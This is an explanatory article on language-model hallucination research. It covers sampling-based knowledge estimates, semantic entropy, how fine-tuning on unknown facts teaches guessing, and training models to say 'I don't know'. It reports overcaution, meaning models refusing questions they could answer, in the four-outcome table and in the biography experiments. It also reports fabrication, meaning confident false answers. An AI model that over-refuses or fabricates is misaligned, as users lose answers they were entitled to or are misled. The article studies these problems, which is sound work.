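# Using a language model's own samples to find what it knows, and training it to say when it does not

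## What a language model knows, and how fine-tuning can teach it to guess

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude generate answers this way, one token at a time. They can produce many facts without looking anything up. Researchers call these facts the model's parametric knowledge because they are stored in its parameters, or weights, which training adjusts. The same process also produces false statements. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and looks confident. A false answer that a model states as fact is a fabrication. "Hallucination" is the more common word, but it also covers other kinds of error.

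Developers can get a rough idea of which facts a model holds by asking it each question many times and counting how often it answers correctly. To try to reduce guessing, they can then use these counts to teach the model to decline questions it usually gets wrong, train it only on the better of its own answers, or reward it for saying that it does not know.

### Training and sampling

A language model is first pretrained to predict each next token across an enormous body of text. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes this as the main stage at which a model acquires facts. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it may well follow a question with more questions, since ordinary text often does the same.

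Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, written by people or by another model, and continue next-token training on those pairs. McGill University's *Lecture 23* equates the method with imitation learning. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to give the answer that a judge preferred. EPFL's *ee 628 Lecture 05 Alignment* (2025) notes that, for open-ended writing, comparing two answers is easier than grading one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a person, an automatic check or a reward model, a second network that predicts the score.

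A trained model produces only probabilities, so a program needs a rule for choosing tokens to get an answer from it. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so two sampled answers to the same question can differ. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them as the model computed them, and lower values favour the more likely tokens. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The question's correctness rate is the share of sampled answers that match the reference answer.

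### What "the model knows this" can mean

Under an early test, a model knew a fact if it correctly completed a single sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". *Defining Knowledge* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. Models can complete one wording correctly and an equivalent wording incorrectly. It is also odd to say a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami.

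How much the choice of test matters is plain from the counts in Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They took questions built from Wikidata facts and put each to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, under ten different prompts, each with four worked examples at the top. Every prompt yielded one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. They sorted the questions as follows:

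| Category | What the model's answers look like | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right under every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right under some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right at all | 36% |

When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, for instance, the model greedily answered "film director" or "actor", and only some of the random samples contained the right answer, "journalist". PaLM 2-S knew 64% of these facts if one correct answer counts as knowing, but 24% if its greedy answer must be right every time. The choice of criterion therefore moves the knowledge boundary, the division between what a model can answer reliably and what it cannot, by 40 percentage points.

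*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines two terms for the same contrast. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, such as the original Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it correctly answers all four test questions, two phrasings in each direction, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A question counts as correctly answered if, out of eight samples, more than half of the gradable answers are right. On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. With reasoning, the 13 models in the study recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know. So the boundary of a current model's knowledge also depends on whether it reasons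 before it answers.

A model can also favour the right answer without ever writing it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge by ranking. It pairs each right answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, and defines the degree of knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. If the only right answer outscores three of four wrong ones, the degree is 0.75. The score can be the probability that the model gives the answer, or the output of a classifier that uses the network's internal activations. The classifier can reveal facts that sampling misses. In 9% of questions, it ranked the right answer first even though none of a thousand samples contained it.

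Anyone who builds training data has to pick one of these senses, usually by setting a "known threshold", the minimum correctness rate at which a question counts as known. A low threshold trains the model to answer questions it mostly gets wrong, while a high one trains it to decline questions it often gets right. Checking the labels won't reveal either problem, because each label is correct under the chosen definition.

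### Four outcomes

Given this boundary, a model that may answer or refuse can do four things. Refusing here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, not turning down harmful requests.

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Question it knows** | Correct answer | Over-refusal |
| **Question it does not know** | Fabrication | Justified refusal |

Models don't fit neatly into the table's cells. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time can be right on one draw and fabricate an answer on the next, and a wild guess is occasionally right. But the table makes it easy to see the problem with counting only fabrications. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. If it refused half the questions at random, it would fabricate only about 20 times, which would look like a great success, but it would also lose about 30 correct answers.

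### How a correct answer can teach guessing

The whole approach rests on the argument that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to guess even when every training answer is true. Goldberg set it out in April 2023, crediting a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. If the model already holds the fact that a training question asks for, training strengthens the route from the question to the stored answer, and that should carry over to other questions. If the model does not hold the fact, training pushes it to produce the answer anyway. It may just memorise the pair, which does little harm or good. Or it may learn more generally to give the right kind of answer whether or not anything in its weights supports it. The developer cannot tell the two cases apart by reading the data, because the answer is correct in both and the difference lies in what the model already holds.

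Leo Gao had made a related point in 2021, in the Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. When a human demonstrator acts on information that the model lacks, the model must imitate them by averaging over what that information might be. Sampling from that average amounts to picking one possibility at random and acting with full confidence that it is true. When the demonstrator knows less than the model, imitation teaches the model to hide what it knows. Goldberg applies this to training one model on another's outputs, where the student learns to make up facts when only the teacher knew the answer, and to refuse when only the student did.

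Goldberg concluded that supervised training could not produce truthful answers on its own and that some form of reinforcement learning was necessary, since it tends to give made-up answers low scores. One reader replied under the post that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had shown supervised models hallucinating less than those that went on to reinforcement learning, and asked for evidence. Controlled experiments followed the next spring.

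### Two experiments from 2024

In March 2024, Kang, Wallace and colleagues turned the argument into a precise prediction in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that has no useful associations for some training questions can still lower its loss by learning how often each answer occurs among them. If a fraction f(y) of these unfamiliar examples has the answer y, the best guess that ignores the question gives each y probability f(y). Kang and colleagues called this an intelligent "blind guess" and predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

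They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B by changing only the targets for unfamiliar examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, one training set spread the correct answers evenly over the four letters. The second did the same for familiar questions, but the answer was B for half of its unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions grew less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over all four letters, and the second's moved towards an even split between B and C.

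The version with short trivia questions bears more directly on refusal. To score unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues drew 12 answers per question from the base model and counted the wrong ones. They fine-tuned one model on the true answer to every training question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. They trained a second to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third had just as many "I don't know" targets, but assigned without regard to familiarity, and its behaviour did not vary with the unfamiliarity of the test question. This control shows that the second model learned when to say "I don't know" because its labels matched the model's own failures, not merely because the data contained refusals.

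Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. With +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, a guess that has probability p of being right scores 5p − 3 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing could never do worse, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering was better only above a 60% chance of success, and the model increasingly abstained. When scoring unfamiliar material, reward models also followed their unfamiliar training examples, which matters when they supervise other models. In biographies from a model trained against a standard reward model, 53% of the facts were true. A reward model that Kang and colleagues had trained to give low scores to unfamiliar material raised this to 64%, compared with 47% for supervised fine-tuning alone.

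The discussion so far concerns questions the model could not have answered anyway. In May 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested how training on new facts affects what a model already knows. Using the four categories above, they built training sets of a fixed size from 12 kinds of relation, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and varied the share of Unknown questions. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on each set for up to 50 passes, or epochs, and tested it on separate questions. The model had no option to refuse, so any drop in accuracy meant an equal rise in wrong answers.

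Training fitted the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and few of the Unknown. Had training stopped there, the Unknown examples would have been nearly harmless: deleting them from the data made almost no difference. Further training fitted them too, and accuracy fell. With half the training set Unknown, test accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end. Across all the runs a straight line described the relation well (R² = 0.86):

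accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (fitted known examples ÷ size of training set) − 8.3 × (fitted Unknown examples ÷ size of training set)

By this formula, fitting the whole Unknown half of a training set lowers accuracy by about 4 points, close to the measured drop. After training to the end on only Unknown questions, the model answered 55.8% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, down from 95.6% at the early stopping point. Training on Unknown questions also lowered accuracy on seven relations that did not occur in the fine-tuning data, so learning where an obscure place is could make the model worse at answering who founded something. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

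Less expectedly, training only on the facts the model knew best led to lower test accuracy than training on facts it knew less firmly. Accuracy was 40.5% after training only on HighlyKnown questions and 43.6% after training only on MaybeKnown ones. Nearly all of the gain came from test questions whose answers the model did not firmly know.

They also tried to fix this by replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to about 36%, a loss of roughly one in six, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Random refusal would have left the accuracy of the remaining answers at 43%, so the model was more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong.

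### Later tests and a rival explanation

Several groups have since reproduced the central effect, mostly on small open models. Long answers seem to suffer more than short ones. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a mixture of known and unknown material. The model's average accuracy on short questions fell by 4.23% relative to the base model, and the share of supported claims in the biographies it wrote fell by 24.51%, from 33.05% to 24.95%.

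It is less clear when the damage happens. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged what a model had learned about others in pretraining, while the model learned the new facts more slowly. Stopping early may therefore offer less protection than it did for PaLM 2-S. Mixing old facts into the new data only partly helped.

The mix of facts in the fine-tuning data matters as well as the number of new ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes each (birth year, death year, university and major) and taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model about some of them. They then fine-tuned it on data in which every example of one attribute was new. The model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it already knew. The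 drop was much smaller when the data contained the same number of new facts but kept some known examples of the attribute. Adding a small number of known facts late in training also restored much of the lost accuracy. If so few facts can restore the answers, many of the facts must have remained in the weights, and training had disrupted the model's use of them.

The most serious challenge is to the explanation that the model learns a habit of guessing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, first repeated the 2024 result on a different model. Accuracy on separate, well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. It did not fall when they left the new facts out. If a habit of guessing were the cause, they reasoned, any new facts should do similar harm. To test this, they taught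 the model the countries of two sets of invented places. One set had names spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and the other had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places dropped by 10.3 points for the spliced names and 2.1 points for the codes. With a million, the drops were 39 points and at most 4.

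Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones whose internal representations resemble theirs. When they penalized the model for drifting away from its earlier output probabilities, the loss fell from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. This is strong evidence that the damage to known facts is largely a kind of forgetting, but it does not rule out learned guessing. Codes look nothing like cities, so a model that learned to guess on questions about codes might not guess on questions about cities. The experiment also measured only questions that the model could answer beforehand, whereas Kang and colleagues had shown what happens on questions that a model could not answer. Fine-tuning on unknown facts probably causes both forgetting and guessing, which call for different remedies. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" addresses the guessing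 but does not restore forgotten facts, though it may stop the model from asserting wrong ones in their place.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, moved the test to ordinary instruction data, where one answer may mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three versions of a dataset, which had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals and differed only in the share of claims in the answers that the model already knew. Then they asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people. The model trained on answers in which half the claims were known refused 13 times, and Wikipedia supported 39.5% of its claims. The model trained on answers with only known claims refused 214 times, and Wikipedia supported 51.8% of its claims.

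Unsupported claims thus fell from roughly 6,500 to 2,500, and supported ones from 4,268 to 2,679. Random refusal cannot account for the whole change, because unsupported claims fell by a larger proportion. But Becker and colleagues attribute the similar gains of their main method to "a more conservative response policy", and the usual score for such biographies favors cautious models because it counts each refusal as fully supported. When a model trained this way fabricates less, it is unclear whether it has become better at telling which questions it will get wrong or only refuses more readily.

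## Estimating what a model knows from repeated samples

Before developers can train a model to answer the questions it knows and decline the rest, they need to estimate which ones it knows. They choose a set of questions, sample k answers to each at a fixed temperature, and decide which answers count as the same. Then they turn the result into a score and pick a cut-off for labelling each question known or unknown. Each of these choices affects the labels, which are then used as training data.

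### Choosing the questions

Most studies use short factual questions because a program can easily grade short answers. The answers should also be hard to guess. A model that picks at random on a four-option exam has a correctness rate of 25% without knowing anything. *Inside-Out*, a 2025 study of hidden knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues, therefore kept only four kinds of question: whom a person married, which company made a product, which record label an artist belonged to, and who wrote a book. Each has a single unambiguous answer that is hard to guess.

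### The correctness rate and the known threshold

When reference answers exist, the simplest score is the correctness rate, the fraction of sampled answers that match the reference. This rate depends on how a match is defined. Exact text comparison takes almost no computation, but it marks "the City of Paris" wrong when the reference is "Paris". In *Inside-Out*, a language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. This method handles paraphrases, but it takes more computation and the judge makes some errors.

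The rate measured from k samples is an estimate of the true rate, which is the share of correct answers in an unlimited number of samples. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/k). For a question the model gets right half the time, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 samples and 5 points with 100.

These errors matter most when the cut-off is extreme. Suppose a developer calls a question known only if all ten samples are right. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the rule labels it unknown about 65% of the time. The table gives the chance that a question is labelled known under this rule and two looser ones.

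| True correctness rate | At least 1 of 10 right | At least 7 of 10 right | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 65% | 3% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Drawing more samples makes the all-correct rule even stricter. With 20 samples, a question the model answers correctly 90% of the time passes only 12% of the time. A threshold set as a share, such as 70% correct, becomes more reliable with more samples, except for questions whose true rate of correct answers is close to the threshold.

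A rule that counts a question as known after a single correct answer has the opposite problem. In their 2024 fine-tuning study, Gekhman and colleagues called a question Unknown only if none of 170 answers was right, and 160 of those answers were random samples. If each random sample has a 1% chance of being right, at least one of the 160 will be right about 80% of the time, and the question will count as known. With ten samples, the chance is about 10%. The same question can therefore change category when more samples are drawn.

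### Scores that need no reference answer

Many questions have no reference answer. For these, developers can measure how consistent a model's answers are, on the assumption that they agree when the model has learned the fact and vary when it is guessing. One measure is the majority share, the fraction of samples that give the most common answer. If ten samples contain three different answers, appearing 7, 2 and 1 times, the majority share is 0.7.

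Entropy uses the whole split. If a fraction pᵢ of the samples gives answer i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the split of 7, 2 and 1, this is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. Entropy separates cases that the majority share treats alike. A split of 7 and 3 has an entropy of 0.61, and a split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has an entropy of 0.94, although the majority share is 0.7 in both.

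Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used this entropy to label training data for refusals. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 0.7, ranked the questions by entropy, and marked the most uncertain half as questions on which the model should express doubt. Splitting the questions in half avoids choosing an entropy threshold, but it labels half of them uncertain however much the model knows. Unlike this method, their main one used reference answers. It compared one model answer per question with the correct one, which took less computation.

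Another family of scores measures how similar the samples are without first sorting them into same and different. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) draws samples at several temperatures and computes a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair. It reports that measures of shared words, which treat each answer as a set of tokens, worked best. Other methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two lists. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead groups answers whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75 and computes the entropy over the groups. Similarity is only a rough guide to agreement, since "She was born in 1912" and "She was born in 1921" share nearly all their words but cannot both be true.

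### Grouping answers by meaning

Entropy over exact wording has the reverse weakness, because it counts different phrasings of the same answer as different answers. Suppose four of the seven matching answers in the earlier example read "Paris" and three read "It's Paris". Entropy over exact wording then rises from 0.80 to 1.28, although the answers differ in meaning no more than before.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) developed an early method for longer text, *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write a main passage at temperature 0 and 20 more passages at temperature 1, then checked each sentence of the main passage against the samples. They compared five ways of measuring support, including embedding similarity, a network trained to detect contradictions, and a prompt asking a language model whether the sample supported the sentence. In the prompt version, a "yes" scores 0 and a "no" scores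 1, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 samples support has an inconsistency score of 0.25. They tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages in which human annotators had found 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. It identified the inaccurate sentences considerably better than methods based on GPT-3's token probabilities, and it needed only the text of the answers.

Semantic entropy applies the same idea to single answers and groups the samples explicitly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to detect confabulations, their term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random draw could have produced a different claim. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C,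 and sometimes KRAS G12D.

1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. It also gives one answer at temperature 0.1, which serves as its best answer and is the one to grade.
2. A second model groups the ten answers. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. The test takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match when the question asks for the capital of France. Each new answer is compared with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if it matches none.
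3. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in it, rescaled so that all the groups add up to 1. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these group probabilities.

When a provider does not reveal token probabilities, a discrete version uses each group's share of the samples. This is the same calculation as in the 7, 2 and 1 example, but it counts meanings instead of strings. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version worked about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

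They tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.698 for a method that used the model's own probability that its answer was true, 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, whereas the classifier got worse on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

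An AUROC of 0.79 means the score correctly orders about four in five pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Refusing the highest-entropy questions would therefore work clearly better than refusing at random, but the model would still refuse some questions it could have answered.

Some of the mistakes come from the grouping. When Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The second model put these in separate groups because a year does not entail a date, so the score wrongly indicated a confabulation. Whether the difference matters depends on why someone asked, which a fixed entailment test cannot take into account.

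For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. They generated questions that each claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer every question three more times, and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Resampling the sentences would not have worked, because one sample might describe the person's family while another describes their career.

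Ten samples also tend to understate the uncertainty, because a small sample misses some of the answers a model could give. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a method from ecology, where small surveys miss some species. If n samples fall into m groups of meaning and f of those groups contain only one sample, the estimated total number of groups is mn/(n − f). The split of 7, 2 and 1 gives 3 × 10/(10 − 1) ≈ 3.3, so the samples have probably revealed most of the possible answers. If ten samples fell into six groups and four of those contained only one sample, the estimate would be ten.

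Adjusting the entropy with a refined version of this count brought ten-sample estimates closer to those from 100 samples. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error for five models fell from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8. McCabe and colleagues also found that the estimated number of different meanings alone flagged wrong answers at least as well as many of the more elaborate scores.

### When every sample is wrong

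All of these consistency scores rely on agreement being a sign of truth. A model that learned a popular misconception in pretraining can repeat it in every sample, and the entropy of its answers will then be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address such errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. For each question, they drew a greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, consistency checks will catch a smaller share of a model's mistakes as models improve.

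Tan and colleagues then tested how well semantic entropy separates each type of error from correct answers. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about chance at best and often worse. This follows almost directly from the definition, because they selected self-consistent errors on which the samples agreed completely. Correct answers could hardly look more certain than that, and sometimes looked less certain. Still, the test shows that a developer who labels questions by consistency alone will label the ones with these errors as "known" and train the model to keep asserting the wrong answers.

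The correctness rate avoids this problem because it is zero for a question the model always gets wrong. Without reference answers, a different model can help detect such errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Classifiers that use a model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, but adding activations from a second model recovered part of the lost performance. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87.

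### Wording and temperature

A score depends on the prompt and sampling rule as well as the model. The 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues includes a question about the capital of Toledo District in Belize. With greedy decoding, PaLM 2-S gave the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", under some prompts and "Belmopan" under others. The prompts differed only in the worked examples that came before the question. A developer who had used only one prompt would have labelled the fact known or unknown depending on which examples it contained.

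*SAC3* (2023) uses this sensitivity to check answers by rewording the question and also asking another model. In its example, a second model correctly answers that 3691 is prime, which conflicts with the original answer and reveals the error. Asking the original model the same question repeatedly might never have produced that conflict.

For answers one token long, one can calculate how temperature affects the score. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.35. If the leading answer is right, its correctness rate rises from 70% to 91%, and its chance of passing the ten-out-of-ten rule rises from 3% to 38%. If the leading answer is wrong, the model looks more certain of it. *HACK* (2025) found this effect in Mistral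 models, where lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of false answers that semantic entropy classed as certain.

Published settings differ widely.

| Study | Samples per question | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Manakul and colleagues | 20 | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | 0.7 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 | 1 |
| Gekhman and colleagues (2024) | 16 under each of 10 prompts | 0.5 |
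| Tan and colleagues | 15 | 0.5 |
| Gekhman and colleagues (2025) | 1,000 | 1 |

A cut-off tuned under one of these settings does not carry over to another, and no single temperature is best for every purpose. For detecting errors in models that answer questions about images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) got the best results at temperatures between 0.8 and 1, because lower temperatures suppressed the variety that the score depends on. For majority voting, the best temperature depends on the number of samples. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that raising the temperature makes single answers less accurate but the majority answer more accurate, provided there are enough samples. With few samples, a lower temperature works better.

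### Knowledge that sampling misses

Even a very large sample at a sensible temperature can miss a fact that the model holds. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues ranked right answers against wrong ones, in pairs, to compare what a model's token probabilities express with what a classifier can read from its internal activations.

They put about 1,700 questions to three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and a language model marked each distinct answer right or wrong. If the samples did not contain the reference answer, which happened for 64% of questions on average, they added it by hand. They then ranked the candidates by three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability the model assigned to the answer being true. The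 internal score came from a linear classifier they trained on separate questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The classifier measured more knowledge than the best external score for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%. For example, if the best external score ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the classifier ordered 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so a developer cannot assume that the same correction for hidden knowledge fits every model.

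One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second. Any score based on counting samples would have labelled this fact barely known or unknown.

On average, all 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of questions. This includes the 9% of questions where the classifier still ranked the right answer first. Some of those successes may be luck, since a random ranking has a fair chance of being right when there are few wrong candidates. Such cases still made up 7.2% of questions when counted only if the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

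It is debatable whether a model knows an answer that it can recognise but does not produce. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and a user who asks Gemma about the Volvo B58 will be told about BMW whether or not this counts as knowing. The correctness rate is arguably the more relevant measure for deciding when a model should refuse, because it describes what the user would get. But hidden knowledge changes what a refusal means, since a model that says "I don't know" may be unable to give an answer that its weights contain.

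It also limits what extra samples can achieve. The greedy answer was right for 21.2% of questions, and the majority answer among 1,000 samples was right for 22.0%. Letting the classifier choose among the samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing reference answers to the candidates, the classifier's accuracy rose to 32.0%. Much of the possible improvement required answers that the models almost never generated.

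### How much current models still vary

The models in most of these experiments are small and old by the standards of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google DeepMind on 24 November 2026, tests whether the best current models give the same correct answer every time to easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 544 elementary prompts in families of four closely related variants and put each prompt to 18 models repeatedly. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

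The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt, but they passed only 85.8% of the families on average when they had to get every variant right on every run. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence of reliability even for the strongest models, and much weaker for the smaller and faster ones.

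The results are weak evidence about memory for facts, because 73% of the wrong answers came from visual tasks. They also make failures on easy questions look more common than they generally are, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries.

For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), fact checkers at the British charity asked leading chatbots the same factual questions every day for ten weeks and graded the responses to 22 of the questions by hand. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, but in a handful of cases their answers changed materially from one day to the next. Some of that variation may come from product updates during the ten weeks, which would not affect repeated samples taken on a single day.

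### The cost of sampling

Sampling k answers to a question takes k times as much computation as sampling one. Labeling 10,000 training questions requires 100,000 answers at 10 samples per question, 1.7 million at the 170 used for PaLM 2-S, and 10 million at the 1,000 used for *Inside-Out*. Grading and grouping the answers add more computation. For semantic entropy, grouping ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison tests entailment in both directions. Gekhman and colleagues call computation a key limitation of *Inside-Out* and say it is why they did not test models with more than 9 billion parameters.

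For many purposes, a small sample is enough. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for a Llama model and found almost no change in how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Calibration, the match between confidence and actual accuracy, improved, but the gains began to level off after about 10 samples. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, separation kept improving up to 15 or 20 samples. A developer who wants to know whether a particular question lies just above or just below a threshold may need many more, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples.

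Repeated sampling is more practical when developers do it once, to build a training set, than when a deployed chatbot has to answer every user's question ten times before deciding whether to reply. For deployed chatbots, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces the computation by using a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations during a single answer and predicts whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training the classifier still requires sampled answers, and running it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models often lack.

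## Asking the model to judge its own answers

Repeated sampling uses the variation in a model's answers to estimate what it knows. In self-evaluation, the model estimates whether an answer is right, or whether it can answer the question at all. This often requires one answer instead of ten, and it might catch an error that the model repeats in every sample. But the estimate comes from the same weights as the answer, so a falsehood stored in them can make both wrong.

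### Forms of self-evaluation

The simplest method combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens into one score, without asking the model anything further. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the score could be their product, 0.36, or their minimum, 0.5. Perplexity, another common choice, adjusts for the length of the answer. Like entropy over exact wording, all of these scores mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about how to word it.

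P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. After the model answers a question, a new prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. The developer reads the probabilities of the two letters instead of a written reply. If "A" gets 0.6 and "B" gets 0.2, P(True) is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

Verbal confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes next to its answer, such as "Confidence: 90%". It works with any chatbot because it needs only text. But the model generates it like any other text, and nothing in ordinary training ties it to the model's accuracy.

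P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's prediction, before it answers, of the probability that it knows the answer. The model has to be trained to make this prediction, using questions it has already attempted many times.

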